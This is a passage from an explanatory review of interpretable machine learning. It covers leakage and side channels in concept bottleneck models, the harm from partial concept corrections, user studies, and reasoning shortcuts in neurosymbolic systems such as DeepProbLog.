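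((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the answers and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, a variance of 1 for the answers and 0.1 for the concepts, the fraction is 0.11 ÷ 1.1, or a tenth. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about a half. A short list of cleanly labelled concepts therefore helps most.

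The bottleneck can also reduce a model's reliance on accidental clues. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The unconstrained network misclassified 62.7% of the shuffled photographs, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck model. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training photographs showed each attribute against many backgrounds.

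### Correcting a finding

If a radiologist sees that the model mistook a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct the predicted value for that finding and have the model recompute the grade. She can't do this with an ordinary network because it has no separate value for each finding. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing predicted findings with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

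The independent model had the lowest error once all ten findings were correct, because its second stage had learned from recorded findings. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the other two. Correcting the findings of a joint model with λ set to 0.01 slightly increased its error. The model's numbers for the findings did not match their labels well, so its second stage had learned from numbers that differed from the true values.

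Corrections also show how the model uses a finding. If the predicted grade drops when someone changes "narrow joint space" to normal, the finding contributed to the grade. This explains the second stage faithfully, but users have to try out changes to get the explanation, because f is a small neural network. The explanation also describes only the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany osteoarthritis without causing it. Changing the swelling value could change the predicted grade even though reducing the patient's swelling would not affect the disease.

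### Why the list of concepts has to be complete

Knees and birds differ in how much of the answer the concepts contain. Practitioners can assess the knee grade from the ten findings, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes, so the rest of the X-ray should add little. A concept list is complete if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

which means that the input X contains almost no further information about the answer Y once the concepts C are available. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles from a list of concepts that does not include scales. However well it predicts the concepts it has, it will make mistakes that an ordinary network could avoid.

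The bird attributes are a less clear case. Koh and colleagues labelled them by majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows show black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged. Each species therefore has its own combination of attributes, and a model that predicted all 112 correctly could identify every bird. But a photograph may hide the legs or the tail. The independent and sequential models got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, about four per photograph, which is enough to confuse similar species.

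A shorter list makes the problem worse. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck model classified 47.6% of the photographs correctly.

Joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck on bird images. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can change the concepts to improve the final answer, which raises the question of what information the changed concept scores contain.

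### How a concept score can carry a hidden code

Suppose a knee model outputs a probability for "bone spur", and a clinician treats any value above 0.5 as a yes. Among knees with a bone spur, the model might output 0.70 for grade 0, 0.71 for grade 1, 0.72 for grade 2 and 0.73 for grade 3. The clinician would see the same finding in all four cases, while the second stage could read the grade from the second decimal place. Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because joint training strengthens any pattern that reduces the error in the grade, as long as the concept predictions remain accurate enough.

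This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines it using mutual information, with C for the true value of a concept and Ĉ for the model's version of it. Leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A finding recorded only as yes or no gives at most one bit of information about the grade. The four-value code gives two bits if the four grades are equally common. A score can also leak information about another concept, for example if the number for "bone spur" partly depends on the joint space.

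Mutual information is hard to calculate for scores that can take any value, so researchers often use indirect tests. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict the bird species from a model's concept scores alone. They then converted every score to yes or no and trained the classifier again. Any accuracy lost had depended on differences that the conversion removed, such as 0.70 versus 0.71.

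A jointly trained bottleneck model with the usual species-level labels classified 69.0% of photographs correctly using full concept scores and 68.5% using only yes-or-no values. For a model that learned from separate labels for each photograph, switching to yes-or-no values reduced accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%. Fine differences in the scores helped, but the classifier kept most of its accuracy without them.

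### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Restricting concepts to yes or no does not remove all leakage, because 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify a species. A network might recognise a crow from its overall appearance and output "black wings" because crows have black wings, even if the photograph does not show them. Training rewards this when every photograph of a species is given the same concept labels.

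Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on the original human annotations to estimate how accurate a model could be if it used only what people had seen in each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while the bottleneck model identified 72.6%. They don't regard 37.5% as a strict limit, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a network may pick up gradations that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Even so, the gap between the two results is large enough to need an explanation.

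The concept accuracies support the same conclusion. The species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that predicted exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the species-level labels, but the bottleneck model scored 95%. To score that high, it had to predict attributes that are typical of the species but absent from the annotations.

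To find the source of the extra information, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use. They trained these models only on the concepts and then fitted a linear classifier to the scores.

| Area available to each concept score | Concepts predicted correctly | Species identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
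| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With patches of 33 pixels, concept accuracy fell about five points, but species accuracy fell 29 points, to near the level that the human annotations support. Much of the original accuracy therefore depended on a wider view of the bird or its surroundings. When Saralajew and colleagues added joint training to the 33-pixel model, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy dropped from 90.4% to 70.6%. They caution that changing the image network may alter more than patch size, so the table does not give an exact breakdown.

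Small patches did not guarantee that a score came from the right part of the bird. With species-level labels, the strongest evidence for head concepts was near the head in 80% of cases, but the strongest evidence for body concepts was near the body in only 18%. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the wings or tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. Labels for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46%.

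If the score for "striped wing" really depends on the bird's head, the second stage has learned to predict the species from a number that reflects the head. A birdwatcher who looks at the wing and corrects the score is then changing a number that doesn't describe the wing. Saralajew and colleagues tested where the scores came from, but not the effect of corrections.

The audit does not cover knees. The knee labels describe individual X-rays, so two patients with the same grade can have different findings, and a network cannot derive the findings from the grade alone. But the knee model with λ = 0.01 shows that joint training can distort medical concepts too.

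### Side channels

Some designers accept that their concept lists are incomplete and let other information reach the decision through a side channel. This is a set of unlabelled values z that the network computes from the image, so the decision becomes ŷ = f(ĉ, z). Koh and colleagues had noted that the side channel may contain its own version of a concept, in which case correcting the visible score does not fully correct the model.

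A popular design of this kind, the concept embedding model, computes two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to the concept's score. The second stage uses the blended lists, which contain far more information than the score. Saralajew and colleagues found that such a model identified 67.5% of birds when trained on labels for individual photographs. A classifier that had only the concept scores reached 52.2%, or 38.8% when the scores were converted to yes or no. With the blended lists it reached 68.6%, so the lists contained information useful for identifying birds that the scores lacked.

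The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The model's score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The concept scores showed almost no reason for these changes.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They replace z with a value that doesn't depend on the image, and count how often the model's answer stays the same. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the side-channel independence score is 60%. A score of 100% would mean that the side channel never affects the answer. (In this example they give a 95% margin of error of two points, but the formula they cite gives about four.)

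They tested five designs on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add. Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores, meaning that their answers often depended on the side channel. This was true even for the digits, where the concepts identify both digits and so contain everything needed for the sum.

Debot and Marra then added a soft constraint to training, a penalty for any difference between a model's answers with and without the side channel. On the digits, models with a neural network as their second stage learned not to rely on the side channel and stayed accurate. On the celebrity photographs, where the concepts are incomplete, making models less dependent on the side channel reduced their accuracy. The loss could be small, however. The best model with a linear second stage reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94%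 without it. With the penalty, its largest weights belonged mostly to concepts such as grey hair, whereas many had belonged to unlabelled values without it.

A second stage as simple as a weighted sum can make a side channel necessary even when the concepts are complete. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two findings is present. No weighted sum of the two findings can express this rule, but a side channel can supply "first without second" and "second without first", which a weighted sum can combine. The second stage would then be easy to read but would depend on values that are hard to interpret. On the digits, the designs whose second stage had this limitation were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both.

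### Learning from an unconstrained model's outputs

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) try to recover accuracy without a side channel. They first train an unconstrained classifier, the teacher, on features from an image network. They then train the second stage of the bottleneck model to match both the teacher's outputs and the correct labels. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a wolf and a 25% chance of showing a husky, the second stage learns that the two are similar, which the label "wolf" alone does not convey.

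On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, this raised the bottleneck's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the teacher. On Places365, a set of scenes, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the teacher. The method closed about a third of the gap to the teacher on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. Changing the vision-language model that scores the concepts could matter more. With a different one and the same image features, the bottleneck reached 90.1% on ImageNet100.

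No expert took part in these tests. The language model GPT-3 generated the concept lists, and a vision-language model measured how well each image matched each concept. Tapli and colleagues show that the concepts make no difference in several recent designs, because both stages only compute weighted sums, and two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one. A model of this kind scored over 85% on ImageNet100 with random strings of letters as its concepts. After Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the first stage, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

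The teacher trains only the second stage, so it cannot put new codes into the concept scores. But the second stage may learn to use any codes already there, and Tapli and colleagues say their models still need checking for leakage.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. He starts from the premise that real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. This is plausible for most tasks, but the knee grade is an exception, since radiologists assess it from a short list of findings.

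He then argues that a model restricted to an incomplete list must lose accuracy, which follows from the definition of incompleteness. He also assumes that people will not accept a large loss for interpretability, and cites user studies in support. That depends on the setting, since a lender legally required to give its reasons may have to accept some loss of accuracy. If all three premises hold, a useful model must let information from outside the concepts affect its decision.

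The most disputed premise is that leakage can be harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if two conditions hold. Sufficiency means that the model's extra information covers what the concepts leave out. Localisation means that information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage both, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the error in the model's answer when every concept is set to its true value.

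He tested this on the bird data with only 22 concepts, adding 500 unlabelled values to the model. This model classified 73.3% of photographs correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about equally well. Its accuracy also rose when he corrected concepts. On average, the two models' second stages shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, while two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.5. He concludes that the leaky model uses concepts much as the model that people call interpretable does.

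Many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, so comparing the weights does not show how much the 500 other values contribute. The accuracies suggest these values contribute a lot. A difference of 25.7 points means the leaky model was right and the independent one wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. In many of those cases the 22 concepts probably did not settle the answer, so an explanation listing only those concepts would leave out something decisive. Debot and Marra's score would measure the other values' contribution more directly. They also warn that a model can respond well to corrections while relying heavily on its side channel.

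Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The second claim is less convincing, because the answer of a model without leakage depends only on the concepts. They therefore faithfully explain its second stage, though the model may often be wrong. A leaky model is right more often, but the concepts explain its predictions less fully.

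He does not rebut the objection that leaked information may include accidental clues, because he regards this as a problem for neural networks in general. But one advantage of a bottleneck is that it helps keep such clues out, as the test with shuffled backgrounds showed, and a side channel gives them another way to affect the prediction. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but want researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

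### When a partial correction makes things worse

A clinician with limited time will correct a few concepts, not all of them. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study what happens then. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors, and the paper revises his earlier argument. It defines the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

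η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the model's average error after the corrections and R(∅) its average error without any. A positive value means that accurate corrections have made the model worse.

This can happen in a hypothetical knee model that tends to miss bone spurs on a certain type of X-ray. Its side channel detects that type, and the second stage has learned to raise the grade whenever that type appears. The model then misses the spur but still predicts the right grade. If a radiologist corrects the finding, the second stage raises the grade for both the spur and the type of X-ray, so the result is too severe.

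Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting the concepts can increase the squared error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The proof relies on constructed cases and does not establish how much harm to expect in practice. On a scale from 0 to 3, for example, the squared error of a grade cannot exceed 9.

In their experiments, harm was more common when the concept list was less complete. Espinosa Zarlenga's training term reduced the harm from correcting every concept, but did not reliably reduce the harm from correcting only some. The term measures the error only after all the corrections, so it does not directly limit the error before then. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any increase in error as the corrections proceed. They report that using both terms made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, without reducing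 the accuracy of the concepts or the answers.

### Whether concepts help people decide

Simulated corrections assume that users always know the true value of a concept and always enter it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested real users in two experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

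Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to work alone, to see the model's answer, to see the answer with six concepts, or to see both and be able to change the concepts. The email concepts included time pressure and requests for a reply, and the sparrow concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. Each participant judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

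| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. They were three or four points ahead of the group that saw only the answer, but that difference was not significant. The experiments show that the models helped people, but provide only weak evidence that seeing the concepts helped further.

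Some results suggest that concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Participants who could change the sparrow concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. They were also more accurate on photographs where they changed a concept (88%) than where they did not (79%). On emails, changing concepts made no difference to accuracy. Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts such as time pressure are more open to interpretation than a striped chest.

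About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which was better than that of people who saw only the answer, though the difference was only just statistically significant. This comparison is no longer fully random, because people who choose to use the feature may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, since excluding such participants made no difference on emails.

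The conditions of the sparrow test also favoured the concepts. Bogani and colleagues selected photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand, which avoided the labelling problems that Saralajew and colleagues found in the full collection. They also trained the two stages independently, which makes hidden codes unlikely.

The participants were members of the public, and clinicians may use concepts differently. Bogani and colleagues mention an earlier study by Furby and colleagues in which people with expertise in dermatology classified images with help from a concept bottleneck model. No group in that study saw only the model's answer, so the study could not show whether the concepts themselves improved the experts' decisions.

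## Logical rules over symbols that a network learns to recognise

A concept bottleneck model needs training images with every concept labelled. Labelling concepts is expensive, so some researchers build hybrids that don't need these labels. They write a logical rule that connects the symbols in an image, such as digits, to the answer, and the network must learn to recognise the symbols from the answers alone. On the standard test of this approach, the rule made the system much more accurate than an unconstrained network. In other tests, systems followed their rules and gave mostly correct answers but assigned the wrong meaning to almost every symbol, so their explanations were false.

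### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard test uses MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digit images. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, such as 8 for a 3 and a 5. The individual digits are unlabelled, but the system is given the rule of addition.

*DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language of the same name for such problems. A program in this language is a set of logical rules in which a neural network supplies some of the probabilities. Addition takes two lines. One declares that a network gives each image a probability of being 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The other states that the answer is z if the first image shows a, the second shows b, and a + b = z. The probability of a sum is therefore

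P(z) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = z

where p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the two images.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of adding the digits in two images, a 0 and a 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1, and the second image 0.2 of being 0 and 0.6 of being 1. Only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 make 1, so the probability that the digits sum to 1 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

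The correct sum is 1, so training adjusts the network to raise this figure. Raising the first image's probability of being 0 by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the total, because the program multiplies it by 0.6. Raising its probability of being 1 by the same amount adds only 0.002. Backpropagation uses these differences to adjust the network's weights, and the network gradually learns to read the first image as a 0, although no training example labels it as a 0.

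The rule still computes every answer after training. It is a hard constraint because a sum has zero probability unless some pair of digits adds up to it. A reader can also see which digit readings led to the answer. In the example, 0.48 of the answer's 0.50 probability came from reading the images as 0 and 1.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an unconstrained network that sorted each pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums.

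| Training pairs | Unconstrained network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The rule raised accuracy at every training-set size, and most when examples were scarce, although DeepProbLog's results with 300 pairs varied widely between runs. Manhaeve and colleagues explain that the unconstrained network has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog has to learn only the ten digits.

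A digit reader trained on single-digit sums could also add two-digit numbers, with 93.4% accuracy and no further training. An unconstrained network trained on 15,000 two-digit sums reached 60.9%.

Rules can also describe faults in the data. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 80% of the training sums with random numbers, the unconstrained network's accuracy fell to 8.8% and DeepProbLog's to 46.4%. They then added a rule that a sum may be random and let the program estimate how often. DeepProbLog's accuracy rose to 73.2%, and the program estimated that 80.3% of the sums were random.

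### The same rule as a penalty

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies a logical rule only during training. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a version in which a network outputs both the symbols and the answer. The penalty is

−log (total probability of all symbols that give the correct answer under the rule)

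For the images of 0 and 1, this total is again 0.50, so the penalty is 0.69. If training raised the total to 0.9, the penalty would fall to 0.11. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary error in the answer.

Engineers can discard the rule after training, which saves memory and computation. Semantic loss is a soft constraint because the network then produces the sum directly, and nothing forces it to match the digits. For example, the network could output the digits 3 and 5 and the sum 9.

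A user can check whether the digits the trained network predicts add up to the sum it predicts. Even if they do, the network may have computed the sum in some other way. In DeepProbLog, the user can follow the addition. The step from pixels to digits remains opaque in both systems.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Suppose a network reads two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the rule is y = a XOR b, so y is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The training data contain only the images and y. Now suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

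| Digits in the images | Correct answer | Digits the network reads | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network misreads all eight digits, but all four answers are right. The training error is already as low as it can be, so more examples of the same kind will not correct the network. For the first pair, the system's explanation would be that the answer is 0 because both images show a 1. This accurately describes a calculation that follows the rule, but both images show a 0.

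This is a reasoning shortcut. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), defines it as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible with symbols that don't match the true ones. The paper also shows how to count shortcuts by working out how many ways the symbols can be changed while every training answer stays correct.

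In the XOR example, a network that reads each digit separately and in the same way can read 0 and 1 correctly, swap them, read everything as 0 or read everything as 1. Only the first two always give the right answer, so swapping is the only shortcut. A network that reads both images together can read each of the four pairs as either of the two pairs with the same answer, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 solutions, of which 15 are shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, in which exchanging symbols leaves every rule satisfied.

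Manhaeve and colleagues encountered the problem in an experiment with images of two coins. They trained two networks, one to read each coin, using labels that recorded only whether the coins showed the same side, which is the XOR rule in another form. The networks could swap heads and tails, and they could also swap coins, so there were four solutions, only one of which was intended. Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found another.

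Ordinary addition is safer when the training data contain every pair of digits, because they then include pairs such as 7 and 7, whose sum is 14. A network that reads both images in the same way must read each as 7 to get that sum. The same argument applies to every other digit.

This protection disappears if the network reads the two images together. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this with training data that covered every pair, examining 30 runs of each method that gave nearly perfect answers. They found shortcuts in 97% of the DeepProbLog runs, 83% of the semantic loss runs, and all runs of logic tensor networks, a method that scores how closely the outputs satisfy a rule. When they made the networks read each digit separately, no run of any method had a shortcut.

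Reading each digit separately may not prevent shortcuts if the training data has gaps. In another test, Marconato and colleagues trained such networks on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then read 4 as 3 and 8 as 9 and still get the correct sum, 12, provided its other readings also produce correct sums. They measured performance with the F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 when there are none. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits. With semantic loss, the scores were 99.3 and 0.2.

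### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car whose rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should, so its driving decisions do not reveal the error.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, but the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". The car may go only if there is neither, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It therefore stops with a probability of 0.92, and its explanation is that the light is red, although it is green.

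Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian is present, the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to there being none, so the ambulance drives on towards the pedestrian. The new rule is correct, but it relies on a distinction that the network never learned.

The ambulance example is imagined, but the same paper also reports tests of DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of images from real driving scenes. The system had to choose among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The rules connected these actions to 21 yes-or-no symbols and excluded contradictions, such as a clear road with an obstacle on it. The table gives average F1 scores on test images over ten runs.

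| System | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog without symbol labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for unvaried symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept network without the rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

When trained without symbol labels, DeepProbLog chose actions about as well as the concept network but was much worse at recognising symbols. For some actions, it gave the same combination of symbols for every training scene, so its explanations of those actions could not show what distinguished one scene from another.

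Symbol labels raised the symbol score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. The action score fell partly because, in many scenes where a left turn was correct, the annotators had marked the symbols needed to justify it as absent.

The table gives only a rough idea of how much the rules reduce performance. In the closest comparison, DeepProbLog with symbol labels scores 2.6 points lower on actions than the concept network. But the concept network also had a side channel of additional unlabelled values, which DeepProbLog lacked, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

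A shortcut does no harm if the system only needs to act correctly on familiar roads. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato and colleagues point out that it matters when people reuse the symbols, read the explanations or try to prove that the system is safe. For example, engineers might prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on. If the network turns on the "red light" symbol for pedestrians instead, the proof does not show that the car will stop for them.

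The "soil" store in the river hybrids lost its meaning in a similar way. Leakage in concept bottleneck models is different because a leaking score may still predict its concept well.

### Labels for some of the symbols

The most direct remedy is for people to label some of the symbols in the training examples. In the XOR example, one image labelled "0" would rule out the swapped reading. In the coin experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues added examples in which they labelled one coin as heads or tails, and a few of these labels were enough for this simple task.

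| Labelled examples | Runs that found the intended solution | Runs that found another solution | Runs that found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Using more than 20 labelled examples brought no further improvement. The labels established which side was heads and also helped many runs find a solution at all.

On the even and odd digits, labels alone were much less effective. DeepProbLog's digit score stayed at 0.1, and the score with semantic loss rose only to 21.5. Marconato and colleagues got better results by combining labels with a penalty that grows when a network uses some symbols much more often than others. The combination raised DeepProbLog's digit score to 88.0 and that of logic tensor networks to 98.6, but semantic loss reached only 41.5. The researchers suspect that the separate layer that predicts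 the sum allows the semantic loss network to rely less on its symbols.

The penalty for unvaried symbols needs no labels and works well against one kind of shortcut. Manhaeve and colleagues tested it on sets of three images, telling the network only that the first two digits add up to the third. The network soon classified every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. This still happened when the penalty had a small weight. With a larger weight the network sometimes learned the correct digits, and with the largest it always did. But the penalty doesn't prevent the network from swapping 0s and 1s, because it may still use both equally often. The penalty may also push training towards wrong answers if some symbols really are rare.

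Another remedy that needs no labels has a second network redraw the images from the symbols. This discourages the first network from using one symbol for several digits. However, the second network can still redraw the images if the first swaps symbols consistently. On the even and odd digits, this remedy alone left all the digit scores near zero.

### Several tasks with the same symbols

Engineers can also train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols under different rules. A shortcut then works only if it gives the right answers in every task. Suppose the XOR network also has to compute a AND b, which is 1 only if both digits are 1. For a pair of 0s, the swapped reading gives 1 AND 1 = 1, but the correct answer is 0, so training penalises that reading.

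Marconato and colleagues tried this in 2023 with only three pairs of digits. When trained only on sums, all three methods scored 0 on the digits. When trained only on products, they scored between 37.6 and 78.1. Training on both raised every digit score to at least 98 without making the answers less accurate. This was the most successful remedy in their experiments, and it required no digit labels.

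This approach requires a second task that separates the confused symbols, along with correct answers for that task. The ambulance's rules would separate them for driving if the training data included emergencies with red lights and emergencies with pedestrians. In many applications, no such task exists, or collecting data for it would cost as much as labelling the symbols.

### Reporting uncertainty about the symbols

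If the training data does not determine what the symbols mean, the system can at least report this. In the XOR example, given images of 0 and 1, it should report that the digits are equally likely to be "0, 1" or "1, 0". Both readings give the answer 1, so the system can still report the answer with certainty.

This requires a network that can represent connections between symbols. Many systems give each symbol a separate probability and multiply these, as in the addition example. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that the two differ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the system would be as uncertain about the answer as about the digits. Training penalises that uncertainty, which pushes the network towards one reading, whether or not it is right.

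In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato and colleagues treat awareness of shortcuts as a separate goal from preventing them. One way to become aware of shortcuts is to train several networks (an ensemble) and look for symbols on which they disagree. In the coin experiment, successful runs reached different solutions, so comparing several of them would probably have revealed the ambiguity.

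The comparison could not have shown which solution was right, and an ensemble does not reveal a shortcut that all its networks have learned. A user who sees that the symbol "pedestrian" is uncertain knows not to rely on it, but still needs labels or another task to correct it. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding an effective remedy without heavy annotation remains an open problem.

### The computational price of readable rules

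Rules can also add computing time. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible readings by ten, from 100 for two digits to 10,000 for four. DeepProbLog reduces the work by converting the rules into a compact calculation that it can store and reuse. For single-digit addition, it needs only 19 calculations, one for each sum. Preparing one took 0.01 seconds on average, but 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game. In the worst case, the calculation grows exponentially with the size of the rules.

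Performance drops more when nobody can supply the rules and the system has to discover them. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) tested this on artificial problems with eight true-or-false symbols, each shown as a handwritten 1 for true or 2 for false. A hidden list of rules determined the correct answer. Each system started with no rules and an untrained network.

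In each generation, the method copies the current system, adds a random rule to some of the copies or shortens the latest rule, trains the copies and selects one to continue from. The evaluation consisted of 150 runs on 30 hidden rule lists with five datasets each, using 20,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing.

The final systems had a median accuracy of 99.2% on the test cases. The mean was lower, at 94.4%, because some runs never found good rules. Ordinary networks trained directly on the answers had a median accuracy above 98%, though some also failed to learn. In the typical run, using readable rules therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all.

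The rule-learning method needed more computation than the ordinary network, which took 100 passes through the training data. Each generation of the rule-learning method contained at least 12 systems, trained for five passes each, so two generations took at least 120 passes, and runs could last up to 500 generations. Thoma and colleagues call this extra computation the price of interpretability, but do not give a ratio of training times. The method would need less computation if experts wrote the rules, because most of it goes into searching for them.

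Some runs also fell into a reasoning shortcut. If the conditions of a new rule were all "true" or all "false", the network sometimes classified every image as the same digit, so the rule always applied. This produced enough correct answers for the system to survive selection. At any given time, up to about 15% of the runs were in this state, although most eventually escaped.

The accuracy figures measure only the answers, not how well the network recognises the symbols. A network could also read every 1 as 2 and every 2 as 1 while the search found rules with all their conditions reversed. The answers would all be correct and the rules fully readable, but each condition would mean the opposite of what it appeared to mean.

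### When a system is interpretable by design

Researchers often call hybrids of networks and logic interpretable by design. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, accept this description only if the logical reasoning is limited in complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the network as in the rules. A user can then trace which symbols led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong. The paper grew out of workshop discussions and reports no new experiments.

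Marra and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the rules in the finished system, as DeepProbLog does, instead of using them only in training, as semantic loss does. The explicit rules faithfully explain the logical step, but not how the network produced the symbols. For that, the paper recommends other methods, such as tracing the computations inside the network. It also states that a correct answer does not show that the system reasoned as its designers intended.

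Marra and colleagues reject the three misconceptions in their title, which are that the logical part must be differentiable, that symbols must be independent of each other, and that such systems cannot handle large problems. None is directly about explanations, but assuming independence can affect them by preventing a system from reporting uncertainty about its symbols. Marra and colleagues point out that designers choose whether to make this assumption, and that DeepProbLog's rules can also express symbols that depend on each other.

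Whether a network learns the intended meaning of each symbol depends on the training data as well as the design. In the test with even and odd digits, DeepProbLog used the same readable addition rule as in the standard test but misread almost every digit. Its users could have discovered this only by checking its symbols against the labels of some images.

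## A rule-based geometry prover guided by a language model

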